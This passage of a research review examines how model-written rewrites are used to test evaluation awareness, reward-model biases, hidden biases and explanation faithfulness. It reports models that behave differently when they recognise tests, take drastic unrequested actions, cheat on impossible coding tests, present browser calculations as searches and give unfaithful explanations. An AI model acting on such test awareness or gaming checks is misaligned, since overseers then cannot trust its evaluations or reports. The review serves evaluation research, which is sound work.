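T(i, j) is the number of items whose label changed from i to j, and N is the total number of items. The weight w is +1 for a change from deceptive to honest or refusal, and −1 for the reverse. It is +0.5 for a change from refusal to honest, and −0.5 for the reverse. The 0.3 is the average relative rise in probe score.

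Since the 0.3 is the same for every target model, AE is just the weighted change in labels multiplied by 3.3. A model that responds only to the change of task would get a high awareness score. The paper also concludes that awareness grows with model size, mainly because gpt-oss-120b scored 0.75 and gpt-oss-20b scored 0.09. That gap could equally come from a difference in how the two models handle requests for advice.

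### What the control and the audit leave open

In the study's one control, the researchers randomly perturbed the prompts' sentences. The probe classified 15.1% of these prompts as ordinary use, almost the same as for the originals. The rise to 26.4% therefore came from the targeted rewriting, not from disturbing the text in general. However, the paper reports only probe scores for this control, not the target models' answers, so we don't know how much random perturbation would have changed honesty and refusal.

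Running the target models on the control would help, but it wouldn't settle the matter. A random perturbation doesn't turn a role-play into a request for advice, and neither would a matched paraphrase. Separating the two explanations requires prompts that change the task without the format, and the format without the task:

| | Looks like a test | Looks like ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Play the character | The original items | A user casually asks the model to join in a role-play |
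| Advise the person | A labelled scenario and question, asking for advice | The selected rewrites |

Xiong and colleagues compared only the top left cell with the bottom right one, which differ in both task and realism. The change of task explains the result if models deceive less in the bottom row regardless of format, and realism explains it if they deceive less in the right-hand column regardless of task.

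The researchers found that deceptive answers were more likely to become honest answers or refusals when the probe score had risen more, especially in the larger models. This would be expected if evaluation awareness affected the answers. But the rewrites that raised the score most may also be the ones that most fully turned the role-play into a personal request, and choosing the best of seven by probe score would favour them. The probe also reads Llama's activations, which the researchers acknowledge may have helped Llama get the highest AE (1.29).

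To check the meaning, the researchers had a model list the changes in each rewrite, then manually audited all 371 against the original intent. This is more thorough than checking a sample, and makes it likely that most rewrites kept the situation, including details such as the strict manager and the coming performance review. But the published examples passed the audit, so the auditors evidently accepted a change from acting to advising and, in Emily's case, the loss of an important fact. The paper doesn't give the auditors' criteria or say how many rewrites they rejected.

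Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) made a simpler change to the task in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*. They gave gpt-oss-20b the same problems in a test-like framing that asked it to show its work and a real-world framing that asked for only the answer. The test-like framing lengthened its reasoning by hundreds of characters or more and made it less likely to give just the answer, with little consistent gain in accuracy. A model that was only following the two sets of instructions could show the same pattern.

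### Whether probes recognise tests or their format

Selecting rewrites with a probe assumes that the probe measures whether a prompt seems to be a test. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, examined this assumption with four groups of prompts, one for each combination of purpose (testing a model or helping a user) and format (structured like a benchmark or casual).

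Using the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Devbunova trained one probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions and casual user prompts of similar length. A second, "paired" probe was trained on all four groups, so that format no longer predicted the label. The table shows the percentage of prompts each probe flagged as tests.

| Purpose and format | Source | Usual probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
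| Test, benchmark format | MMLU, ARC and GSM8K questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Test, casual format | First lines of dialogues in MuTual, a reasoning test | 0.0 | 100 |
| User, casual format | ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User, benchmark format | ShareGPT prompts rewritten by DeepSeek-V3 | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The usual probe flagged 94.5% of the user prompts after DeepSeek rewrote them in a benchmark format. It flagged almost none when DeepSeek made user prompts formal and impersonal without adding structure. The probe was evidently responding to features such as lists of answer options, not to a formal tone.

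Flagging the reformatted prompts was less clearly a mistake. The instructions for multiple-choice rewrites required exactly four answer options, which the user had never supplied, so the rewriter turned a request for help into what is, in effect, a test question. Xiong and colleagues' rewriter made the opposite change, turning test items into requests for help.

DeepSeek also included answers in some of the rewrites, for example by filling in an "Answer:" field, although its instructions prohibited this. The probe flagged only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites with these leaked answers in place, and 94–95% after Devbunova removed them. The leak had hidden part of the effect she was trying to measure, probably because real test questions don't contain their own answers. The probe also reads the activations at the last token of the prompt, where a leaked answer would often be.

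Leaked answers are easy to find, but a rewriter's phrasing is harder to remove. Devbunova takes the paired probe as evidence that a probe can learn the real difference between testing and use, but it could have learned to recognize the sources of the prompts instead. Each of the four groups has its own source, and only one was written by DeepSeek. The probe could have learned to classify benchmark questions in DeepSeek's style as "use" and other benchmark questions as "tests", and to separate the casual prompts by whether they resembled MuTual or ShareGPT.

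The held-out prompts came from the same four sources, so results on them can't rule this out. Two results make it more plausible. The paired probe flagged every held-out MuTual prompt, although an opening line of dialogue without its question hardly tests anything. It also flagged none of the 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which are safety evaluations. A more convincing experiment would have the same model rewrite all four groups and would test the probe on sources absent from its training data.

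### Neutral paraphrases that change test recognition

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied how rewriting prompts affects a model's judgement of whether it is being tested. One experiment used 400 questions from a benchmark in which a model must tell test prompts from deployment prompts. The mildest rewrite was a neutral paraphrase, which a judge model picked from three candidates.

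This paraphrase significantly lowered the accuracy of 13 of 36 open models. The reported average change was −5.1 percentage points, but accuracy rose for some models and fell for others. The experiment measured how well models recognised tests, so it doesn't show that the paraphrases made any model less honest or less safe. However, the result means that a drop in test recognition after a realism rewrite may have nothing to do with realism.

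Nayan and colleagues also gave Devbunova's four groups of prompts to 32 models. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test prompt as more test-like than a randomly chosen user prompt, where guessing gives 0.5. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.676 on ordinary chat transcripts but 0.508 on these prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 0.644 to 0.491. Both classified most benchmark-formatted prompts as tests, whatever their purpose. The best of the 32 models reached only 0.622. These are the same DeepSeek rewrites, so the same doubt applies about whether a user prompt with four answer options is still a user prompt.

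A further experiment measured safety behaviour. A judge model recorded how often 35 models complied with harmful requests under different framings:

| Framing | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Original request | 18.0% |
| Academic framing | 18.1% |
| The situation is real | 12.2% |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% |

The "real" framing lowered compliance by about six points compared with the original prompts, but telling models that a grader would assess them lowered it by only one point less. Most of the drop therefore can't come from models believing that the situation was real. Perhaps either statement makes the request seem more serious. The academic framing left average compliance unchanged, so adding a framing wasn't enough by itself to lower it.

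Rewriting can also change a model's statements about being tested without removing the information from its activations. On the 400 questions, heavier rewrites lowered Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a probe trained on the original questions still separated test from deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.99. The probe may have learned some other difference between the two sets of questions. Even so, the result suggests that a rewrite's realism should not be judged only by how rarely the target model mentions a test.

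### Realism edits in the laboratories' own audits

AI companies face the same problem in longer, interactive tests. Anthropic has used its auditing tool Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Petri gives an "auditor" model a short description of a scenario, called a seed. The auditor plays the user and invents the results of any tools that the model being tested uses, and a judge model then scores the transcript. Researchers can make the audit more realistic by editing the seed or having the auditor revise its messages.

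For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), staff rewrote seeds by hand, and a classifier prompted the auditor to rewrite implausible actions before the target saw them. In tests on ten target models, the two changes together lowered measured evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%, compared with 21.7% for the new seeds alone and 37.2% for the classifier alone.

Most measures of misbehaviour stayed about the same, but several models took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. Anthropic's staff read the transcripts and found that some models had probably missed the opportunities for misbehaviour, because the realism edits had moved these opportunities later in the conversation and surrounded them with routine material. The lower scores alone might have looked like evidence that models behave better when a situation seems real.

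Anthropic tried to remove implausible details from scenarios while keeping the parts the test needs. This distinction comes from *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute. A scenario can look like a test because of its environment, such as fake-looking tool results, or because of its task, such as an unusual chance to sabotage safety research.

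To test the effect of the environment separately from the task, they summarised the tasks in real coding sessions from their own institute and had the auditor simulate a new session for each one. The models they tested could barely tell these simulations from the real sessions, and the best reached 62% accuracy. The models identified simulated sessions more often in the sabotage scenarios, which suggests that the task itself helped them recognise the simulations.

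The institute also found that its auditor, which the researchers had told to look for misalignment, sometimes reframed harmless tasks to make them more troubling. For instance, it turned a project to improve a model's mathematics into one to teach models to solve pupils' homework instead of helping them learn. Target models sometimes refused this version. The researchers added a set of scenarios without the instruction to look for misalignment, so that refusals would be better evidence of how models respond to the original task.

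Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code to copy or adapt, so it had less to invent. They measured realism by showing a judge model one audit and one real transcript and counting how often the judge picked the audit as the real one. A rate of 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart. In audits where the target had to fix code that could never pass a test, the resources raised the rate from 4.6% to 32.8%.

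The target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cheated on the test about as often as before. Xiong and colleagues' study found large changes, possibly because the task did not stay the same there as it did here. The comparison is only suggestive, since it involves a different kind of misbehaviour and a single main target model. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, the resources also had little effect, and the realism rate stayed near zero until the researchers rewrote the seed, which raised it to 15.0%. Realism in that case came mostly from changing the scenario, which is the step most likely to change what the test measures.

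The most direct check on that risk is *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which had contributors from the AI Security Institute and Anthropic. A copy of the target model criticises each of the auditor's planned actions, the auditor revises the action, and another copy picks the most realistic version. Realism rates rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5.

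The team also had judge models score how closely each audit followed its seed's purpose. The score fell for all four target models, including a drop from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5. To find out why, the researchers replaced GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 in one role at a time. The score recovered only when Opus wrote the criticism. GPT-5.5 took the seed's purpose into account in about 9% of its criticisms, compared with 49% for Opus. The loss therefore came from the model that guided the rewriting, not from the behaviour of the model under test, although this experiment covered only ten seeds.

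When the audits were made more realistic, concerning behaviour rose in three target models and fell in GPT-5.5. For all four models, the realistic audits were longer, more gradual and less blunt than the originals. In the original audits, GPT-5.5 often took drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, when it had found documented wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to stand down and had no human to turn to. The realistic audits never combined these three conditions, which partly explains GPT-5.5's lower score.

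GPT-5.5's score also fell on seeds where the audit had kept to its purpose, so a rewrite can pass that check and still remove the trigger. The check relies on judge models that nobody validated for this task. The team compared only its measure of spoken evaluation awareness with human labels, using 65 transcripts.

Williams and colleagues use real ChatGPT conversations instead of rewritten prompts. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the resulting transcripts as tests, close to the 5.38% for real traffic. After release, OpenAI checked the simulation's forecasts against the model's actual behaviour. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 comparisons, while the company's usual set of difficult prompts did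 so in 7.

The largest error in the GPT-5.4 forecast was for a habit of using the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, which was 21 times as common as predicted. The researchers attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools respond. The method also finds only failures that past conversations provoke. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million, so evaluators still have to write scenarios for rare, high-stakes situations.

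## Model-written pairs in tests of reward models, hidden biases and explanations

Most model-written pairs test something narrower than whether a whole scenario is realistic. Researchers use them to check whether a reward model overrates jargon, whether a model that screens job applicants favours one group, and whether a model's explanation gives the real reasons for its answer.

### Reward models and exaggerated answers

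Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five features that reward models might overrate: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user (sycophancy). For each feature, they took 100 questions, had GPT-4o answer them and used double rewriting to turn each answer into a pair, with the feature exaggerated in only one version. Three people voted on each pair, and four reward models and three judge models also chose between the answers.

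The reward models preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. They preferred the answer with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. The judge models preferred the sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Reward models chose the list-formatted answer in 89.5% of pairs, but people chose it about as often.

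People and the reward models judged the same texts, so the gap between their preferences is a real disagreement about those texts, even if GPT-4o made other changes, for example dropping a helpful detail while adding jargon. It is less clear which feature caused the disagreement. In the published example of vagueness, the vague answer is a series of short points with headings, while the specific answer is in prose. Reward models that favour lists could score the vague answer higher for its format. Double rewriting can't remove this problem if GPT-4o adds headings whenever it makes an answer vaguer.

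The instructions for jargon, vagueness and sycophancy also didn't tell GPT-4o to leave everything else unchanged, unlike those for length and lists. The voters only said which answer they preferred, and nobody checked separately whether the rewrites had kept the content.

The votes were also noisy. Reported agreement for length was 71.9%, counting a 3–0 vote as 1 and a 2–1 vote as two thirds, so only about 16% of the decided pairs can have had a unanimous vote, no more than random voting would produce. A model's disagreement with the majority on a single pair therefore means little. The overall gap for length is harder to dismiss, because random votes would have put the human figure near 50%, not at 33.7%. The voters agreed more often on vagueness, but they were three of the researchers and knew what the study was testing.

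### Retraining on the pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models. They took pairs from the original training data in which neither answer had the feature, and had GPT-4o add it to the answer people had rejected, leaving the preferred answer unchanged. They trained the reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, sometimes with extra examples from real conversations. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

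| Feature | Preference for the exaggerated answer | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Agreement with human judgments clearly improved only for the models trained against vagueness and jargon. For lists and sycophancy, it may have fallen slightly. The reward models hadn't overrated these two features before this training, so it probably made them underrate both. Average scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

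Training could also have taught the reward models to penalise signs of GPT-4o's rewriting along with the jargon, because GPT-4o had rewritten only the losing answer in every new training pair. The test pairs wouldn't reveal this, because GPT-4o rewrote both answers and a general penalty would lower both scores. Comparing the scores of original answers and plain paraphrases before and after training would test for it directly. Having GPT-4o paraphrase the winning answers too would remove much of the risk. Bharadwaj and colleagues also don't report how training against one feature changed the models' response to the other four, although training against length, jargon and vagueness together reduced all three preferences.

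### Models that propose the biases to test

Choosing five features in advance leaves out any bias that the researchers didn't think of. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, therefore had a model propose the candidates. They were looking for features that change a decision although the model doesn't cite them in its written reasoning. Seven target models screened résumés, approved loans and admitted students to a university. The procedure had five steps:

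1. OpenAI's o3 read 30 varied inputs for each task and proposed features that might affect the decision, with instructions for adding and removing each one.
2. GPT-4.1-mini wrote two versions of every test input, one with the feature and one without it or with its opposite.
3. GPT-5.2 rated up to 100 pairs per feature from 1 to 5 for how well they isolated it. The researchers dropped the feature unless at least 75% of its pairs scored 4 or 5.
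4. The target model made a decision on both versions, and GPT-5-mini checked whether the reasoning cited the feature. The researchers dropped features that the model cited in more than 30% of the pairs with different decisions. (They had already dropped features that it often cited on the unedited inputs.)
5. A statistical test determined whether the feature shifted decisions in a consistent direction.

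The last step uses McNemar's test, which ignores pairs with the same decision on both versions. Let b be the number of inputs that the model accepts only with the feature, and c the number that it accepts only without it. The test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

If the model reacts to rewording at random, the counts b and c grow together and the statistic stays small, so the design doesn't need a paraphrase baseline for that kind of instability. But a side effect that always favours the same version adds to only one of the two counts.

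### Stopping rules and confounded rewrites

Testing dozens of features produces false alarms by chance, and checking the results repeatedly produces more. Arcuschin and colleagues first divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of features tested. They then ran the test in stages, starting with about 200 inputs and doubling the number each time. At a stage where they had used a share t of the inputs, a feature counted as significant only if its p-value was below

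2 × [1 − Φ(z / √t)]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the cut-off that corresponds to the final threshold. With 100 features, the final threshold is 0.0005, but the threshold halfway through the data is only about 0.000001, so testing can stop early only when the evidence is very strong. Once at least 25 pairs had produced different decisions, the researchers also dropped any feature that had less than a 1% chance of reaching significance in simulations. Together, the two rules cut the cost by about a third.

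Stopping rules protect against chance results, but not against a rewriter that changes more than the intended feature. To catch such changes, GPT-5.2 rated the pairs, which led to the removal of 235 of 556 features (42%), including all three versions of résumé length. GPT-4.1-mini had lengthened résumés by adding duties and achievements and shortened them by deleting these, so a preference for the longer version could have been reasonable. Rewriting probably can't isolate some features at all.

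To check the ratings, one of the researchers rated 75 pairs and was within one point of GPT-5.2 on 80% of them. This is a lenient standard, since a one-point difference, between a 3 and a 4, can change whether a pair counts as acceptable.

The pipeline flagged 52 biases, which shifted acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. All the gender effects favoured women, and all the race or ethnicity effects favoured minorities. These results are the best protected against the rewriter's own biases, because most of the pairs differ only in details such as names and pronouns, and o3 often proposed the same bias in both directions. When it proposed "favours male", the male version had the added feature, and the models still preferred the female version.

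The reversal matters because the rewriter may tend to improve whichever version receives the feature. In a separate check on Gemma 3 12B, adding any of nine features to a résumé raised the acceptance rate. The four that the pipeline had flagged as biases raised it by an average of 1.6 points. The five it had not flagged, such as a more professional email address, raised it by an average of 2.0 points. Some of those five deserve credit from an employer, but the result shows that a shift of two points is not unusual for an edited résumé.

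The results for writing style show no such reversal. Both Gemma models preferred loan applications in formal language, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. In the published pair, the casual applicant wants a holiday to "just relax and have some great times", while the formal applicant wants a "much-needed" holiday for the whole family. The formal version therefore adds family and need as reasons to approve the loan, yet formality passed the filter.

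The researchers ran a better control for Spanish fluency, which raised QwQ-32B's acceptance of job applicants by 4 points. They added French, German or Mandarin to 200 résumés instead, which is the same kind of text and a similar qualification. Across four models, Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while the effects of French and German ranged from −2.5 to 2 points. Mandarin had a clear effect on only one model. This suggests that the models respond to Spanish in particular, perhaps as a sign of ethnicity. However, the researchers didn't correct these comparisons for multiple testing, and QwQ-32B was not among the four models.

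They also tested the pipeline on biases they had planted. They instructed Gemma 3 27B to always approve or reject loans because of a given feature, and either to hide this or to state it openly. The pipeline found 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. But these instructions have a much larger effect than the few points in the main results. They also didn't plant any faulty rewrites, so the experiment doesn't measure how often side effects cause false alarms.

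### Comparing explanations with real influences

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) used edited questions to test whether a model's explanations are faithful, meaning that they give the reasons that influenced its answer. GPT-4o listed the concepts in a question, such as a patient's age or symptoms, and rewrote the question to remove or replace one of them. The target model answered each version 50 times, because both answers and explanations can vary between runs (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026).

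Each concept gets two scores. Its causal effect is the average, over the edits of that concept, of

Σ P′(y) log [P′(y) / P(y)]

where P(y) is the probability of answer y on the original question and P′(y) is its probability after the edit. The second score is the share of explanations that imply the concept mattered, according to GPT-4o. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two scores across the concepts in a question. It is high if the explanations often mention the concepts with large effects and rarely mention the others.

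On 30 questions from a test of social bias, average faithfulness was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical exam questions, it was 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 for the same models in that order. The margins of error are around ±0.3, so the ranking of the models is uncertain.

The individual cases are more informative. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks which of them is "generally incompetent". GPT-4o almost always answered that this couldn't be determined because the evidence was ambiguous. After an edit removed the references to the men's wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man who had asked for help with measurements. The evidence was no less ambiguous, so the mention of wealth must have contributed to the refusal to choose. Matton and colleagues think safety training is the likely cause. They checked the edits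 behind each such example by hand, so an accidental change is unlikely to explain the result.

They also read 50 randomly chosen edits from each dataset and found errors in 6% of the social bias edits and 10% of the medical ones. One edit was supposed to swap two people's races but also swapped their genders. Another removed the word "man" from a patient's description but left "he" and "his".

A rewrite can also follow its instructions and still fail to remove the information. In one medical question, a young woman described as anorexic collapses at cheerleading practice, insists that she is fat and refuses to eat. All three models mentioned the eating disorder in every explanation, but deleting the mention of anorexia from the question barely changed their answers. The models could presumably infer the disorder from the rest of the case. If so, the test marked truthful explanations as unfaithful.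 Replacing a concept with a different value avoids much of this problem. The researchers did this for social bias but not for medicine, because the effects of a small clinical change are hard to judge. The medical scores may therefore be too low.

Matton and colleagues didn't include a plain paraphrase for comparison. This wouldn't matter if rewording had the same effect in every edit, because adding a constant to every causal effect leaves the correlation unchanged. But removing the results of a physical examination changes far more text than removing a patient's age, and the re-analyses with matched paraphrases found that models change more answers when more of the text changes. Concepts that take up more text may therefore seem more influential than they are, which could raise or lower the faithfulness score.

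### Real neighbouring cases instead of rewrites

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object to this kind of editing because changing one concept at a time doesn't test how concepts combine, and because model-written edits can be irrelevant or unrealistic. When they applied Matton and colleagues' method to breast cancer records, some of the edited records were medically inconsistent. They also warn against making the edited case too different from the original, because predicting the model's answer then depends on what else the model knows.

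Their alternative is to find similar cases that already exist. They used seven datasets stored as tables, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and turned the records into text. They paired each record with another that differed in at most two features. A second model, the predictor, saw the target model's answer to one case and guessed its answer to the other. It guessed once without the target model's explanation and once with it. If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it, the score is

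(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79% scores 0.3, because it removes 30% of the errors. Across 7,000 pairs, all 18 target models had positive scores, from 0.11 to 0.37.

This method has no rewriter to add its own style, leave an edit half finished or invent an impossible patient. Pairs that differ in two features also test some combinations that single edits miss.

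Pairing existing cases gives researchers less control over what differs within a pair. If two features differ and the answer changes, the pair doesn't show which feature was responsible. Researchers also can't compare two patients who differ only in gender unless both are on record, and unusual cases may have no close neighbours. The method also needs data with clearly defined features, so Mayne and colleagues used model-written edits to apply their measure to a social bias test written as text, using a method based on that of Matton and colleagues.

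The two studies also measure different things, so their results don't conflict. An explanation might leave out gender even though it affects the answer, and still improve predictions because most of the neighbouring cases differ in something else. Explanations may also help by describing how any competent model would approach the task. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. Average scores for the five model families fell from 0.30–0.36 to 0.28–0.33. The model's own explanation was consistently better, but another model's explanation provided about nine tenths of the benefit.

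One of the clearest failures in their study came from a pair of cases that differed only in the victims' genders, a control that most real neighbours lack. GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were reversed, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Each model answered each case only once, so chance could have played a part, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

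## How to check that a rewrite kept the meaning

Whether a rewrite kept the meaning depends on what the test measures. Changing a patient from a man to a woman makes no important difference if the patient has a broken wrist, but it matters if the patient has pain in the lower abdomen. Evaluators therefore need to list what must stay the same before choosing how to check it.

### What has to stay the same

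Most lists draw on five properties, and a rewrite can break any one of them while keeping the others.

| Property | A rewrite that breaks it |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | "At least three dogs" becomes "exactly three dogs" when the photo shows five |
| Facts | A request to spread false rumours loses the word "false" |
| Task | The model advises a liar instead of playing one |
| Stakes | A late school essay becomes a late safety report |
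| Difficulty | The passage now states an answer that readers used to have to infer |

A plain paraphrase should keep the facts, the correct answer, the task, the difficulty and the stakes. A contrast set about negation has to change a fact and usually the correct answer, but it should keep the task and the difficulty the same. A rewrite that tests evaluation awareness should change only the signs of a test, and the task and the stakes are the easiest to change by accident.

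The right standard can also be loose. To test whether a toxicity classifier reacts to mentions of minorities, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, had LaMDA, a Google language model, remove these mentions from harmless internet comments. One comment said that some people are born transgender, and LaMDA replaced "transgender" with "left-handed". The new comment is about something else but is just as harmless, so it works for this test, though it would be useless in a test of factual knowledge about gender.

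Fryer and colleagues scored 191 LaMDA rewrites of comments about Islam from 0 to 4 for similarity of meaning. A 4 meant that LaMDA had only removed the mention of Islam, a 3 allowed a similar or neutral replacement, and a 2 allowed a change of topic. Of these rewrites, 62.3% met all the other criteria and scored at least 2. The share fell to 39.3% when the minimum score was 3 and to 14.1% when it was 4, so a pass rate means little unless the minimum score is also reported.

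### When the smallest edit is the wrong one

Keeping edits small protects most of the five properties, but a change to one event often has consequences elsewhere in the text. *CoBe* (Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues) tests whether models get these consequences right, using a benchmark of 2,377 short scenarios. In one, a bartender mixing a Margarita bumps the cutting board and knocks a green citrus wedge onto the floor. If he had been mixing an Old Fashioned, the wedge would have been orange, so an edit that changes only the drink's name makes the scenario inconsistent.

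Under a rule from the theory of causation, an editor works out the background conditions from the original text, makes the change, and then updates only what the change would have caused. Earlier events and unrelated facts stay as they were. Each CoBe scenario lists what must change and what must not, and some also specify whether a quantity should rise or fall. Connecting words have to fit the new story too, so "due to the heatwave" may have to become "despite the heatwave".

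Models often change too much when rewriting. In one scenario, a surgeon sees a clear fracture on a scan and schedules an operation. Raghavan and colleagues asked for a version in which he recommends physiotherapy instead. Claude Opus 4.7 also removed the fracture, which turned a dubious decision into a sensible one. The example was meant to teach medical staff when to report a colleague, but the rewrite left nothing to report. A rewritten safety test could likewise stop testing what it was meant to test.

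The three leading models in the study averaged 53.94%, with little difference between them. This score probably understates their ability, because the judge, also Claude Opus 4.7, was strict. Three experts reviewed 100 rewrites by one model, and their majority accepted 67. The judge accepted only 48, rejecting 21 that the experts had accepted and accepting two that they had rejected. Raghavan and colleagues attribute the disagreements to specialist knowledge and to grammar that people let pass. The experts agreed only moderately with one another (kappa of 0.5).

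Some of the lists are debatable too. In one scenario, someone hears that parking near a temple fills up early and leaves home before sunrise. According to CoBe, the person would still leave before sunrise if there were plenty of parking. In GPT-5.4 Pro's rewrite, the person leaves later, which seems reasonable. The models also had to infer what to keep. A rewriter given the two lists along with the text would probably make fewer mistakes, and reviewers can use the same lists as a checklist.

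### What each check catches and misses

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | Drift to another subject | Small changes that reverse the meaning |
| Two-way entailment | Added or missing facts | Changes of task or stakes |
| List of facts | Changes to anything on the list | Anything nobody listed |
| Rewriting back | Details that the rewrite lost for good | Changes that the second rewrite undoes |
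| Judge model | Any change that its instructions name | Errors it shares with the rewriter |
| Blind human review | Changes of task or stakes | Subtle changes, and ones that reviewers tolerate |

An embedding turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Comparing embeddings takes little compute and catches rewrites that have changed the subject. But it can miss an added "not", which reverses a sentence's meaning and barely changes its subject. Fryer and colleagues required every rewrite to pass two similarity measures, one based on shared word sequences and the other on embeddings, and a classifier trained to detect remaining mentions of the minority group. Human reviewers then found that about 29% of the rewrites of texts about Islam still referred to it. Similarity measures can't detect this failure, because leaving the mention in place makes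 a rewrite more similar to the original.

Even a perfect measure of similarity would not show whether the correct answer had changed. In *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021), people rated the output of three programs that reword texts to fool a classifier. The program whose texts they judged most similar to the originals was not the best at preserving sentiment.

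Two-way entailment checks whether each version follows from the other. "The man wears red glasses" entails "The man wears glasses", but the reverse doesn't hold, so the check detects the missing detail. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) accepts a paraphrased question only if an entailment model scores it above 0.75 in both directions. The model was trained on MultiNLI, so it may have picked up the cues in that dataset's hypotheses. Entailment is also poorly suited to questions and instructions, because they are neither true nor false.

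A list of facts is easiest to check when the facts are numbers. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) has Gemini 2.5 Flash paraphrase mathematics problems and retries until the paraphrase has exactly the same numbers as the original. This catches lost or altered figures with almost no effort. But a paraphrase that swapped Anna's three apples with Ben's five would still pass, so each entry on the list should state who did what as well as the number.

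Rewriting back uses the same round trip as double rewriting, but here the purpose is to compare the returned text with the original. If the first rewrite removed a detail completely, the second can only restore it by guessing. However, the returned text can match the original even when the first rewrite changed the meaning. For example, the first rewrite might turn a role-play into a request for advice, and the second might turn it back into a role-play.

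### How judge models compare with people

A judge model can check for any of the five properties if its instructions name it. The instructions in *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) are a good starting point because they cover whether two questions carry the same assumptions and whether either adds or removes a constraint. For safety prompts, the instructions should also cover the task and the stakes.

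*Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 judge models with 90 native English speakers. Four Llama and Qwen models edited news items, film reviews and inference pairs to change the correct label. People then labelled 45 edits for each combination of rewriter, editing method and dataset. The study ranked the judges by how close their share of changed labels was to the share based on people's labels.

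The table shows the average rank (lower is better) by the judge's relationship to the rewriter. Three of the figures come from the paper's text, and the other three are averages of the ranks in its appendix.

| Judge | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Independent of the rewriter, not trained on the dataset | 4.15 |
| Same model family | 4.46 |
| Same model | 5.33 |
| Majority vote of all judges | 5.42 |
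| Rewriter retrained on another model's output | 5.58 |
| Independent of the rewriter, trained on the dataset | 5.86 |

Independent judges did best, though their lead over judges from the rewriter's family was small. Judges trained on the dataset did worst, even though they were generally the most accurate on ordinary items. Wang and colleagues suggest that this training biased them. The judges may have learned cues that an edit leaves in place, such as the word "horror" in a film review whose verdict has changed.

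Even the best judge was off by an average of 22.78 percentage points. The judges mostly counted too many changed labels for film reviews and too few for news items and inference pairs, so no single correction would fix the errors. Matching a rate is also easier than being right about individual edits, because a judge and a human could each count half the edits as changing the label and still differ on every edit.

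The human labels have problems too. Annotators judged that every inference edit in the sample had changed the label, for all four rewriters. That is hard to believe, and Wang and colleagues warn that the annotators may have relied on inserted keywords. For example, when Llama 3 70B tried to turn a baseball story into business news, it wrote that a pitcher "struck out 14 deals". Pairs of annotators also agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.55). Human error therefore explains part of the gap between the judges and the annotators.

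Requiring two judges to agree can reduce mistakes. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, used this rule to check edits meant to change one attribute of a text, such as a reviewer's opinion of the food, without changing another, such as their opinion of the service. The judges didn't know which text was the edit or which attribute should have changed. In checks against human labels and planted errors, they rejected 84% of failed edits, and 94% of the pairs they accepted were correct.

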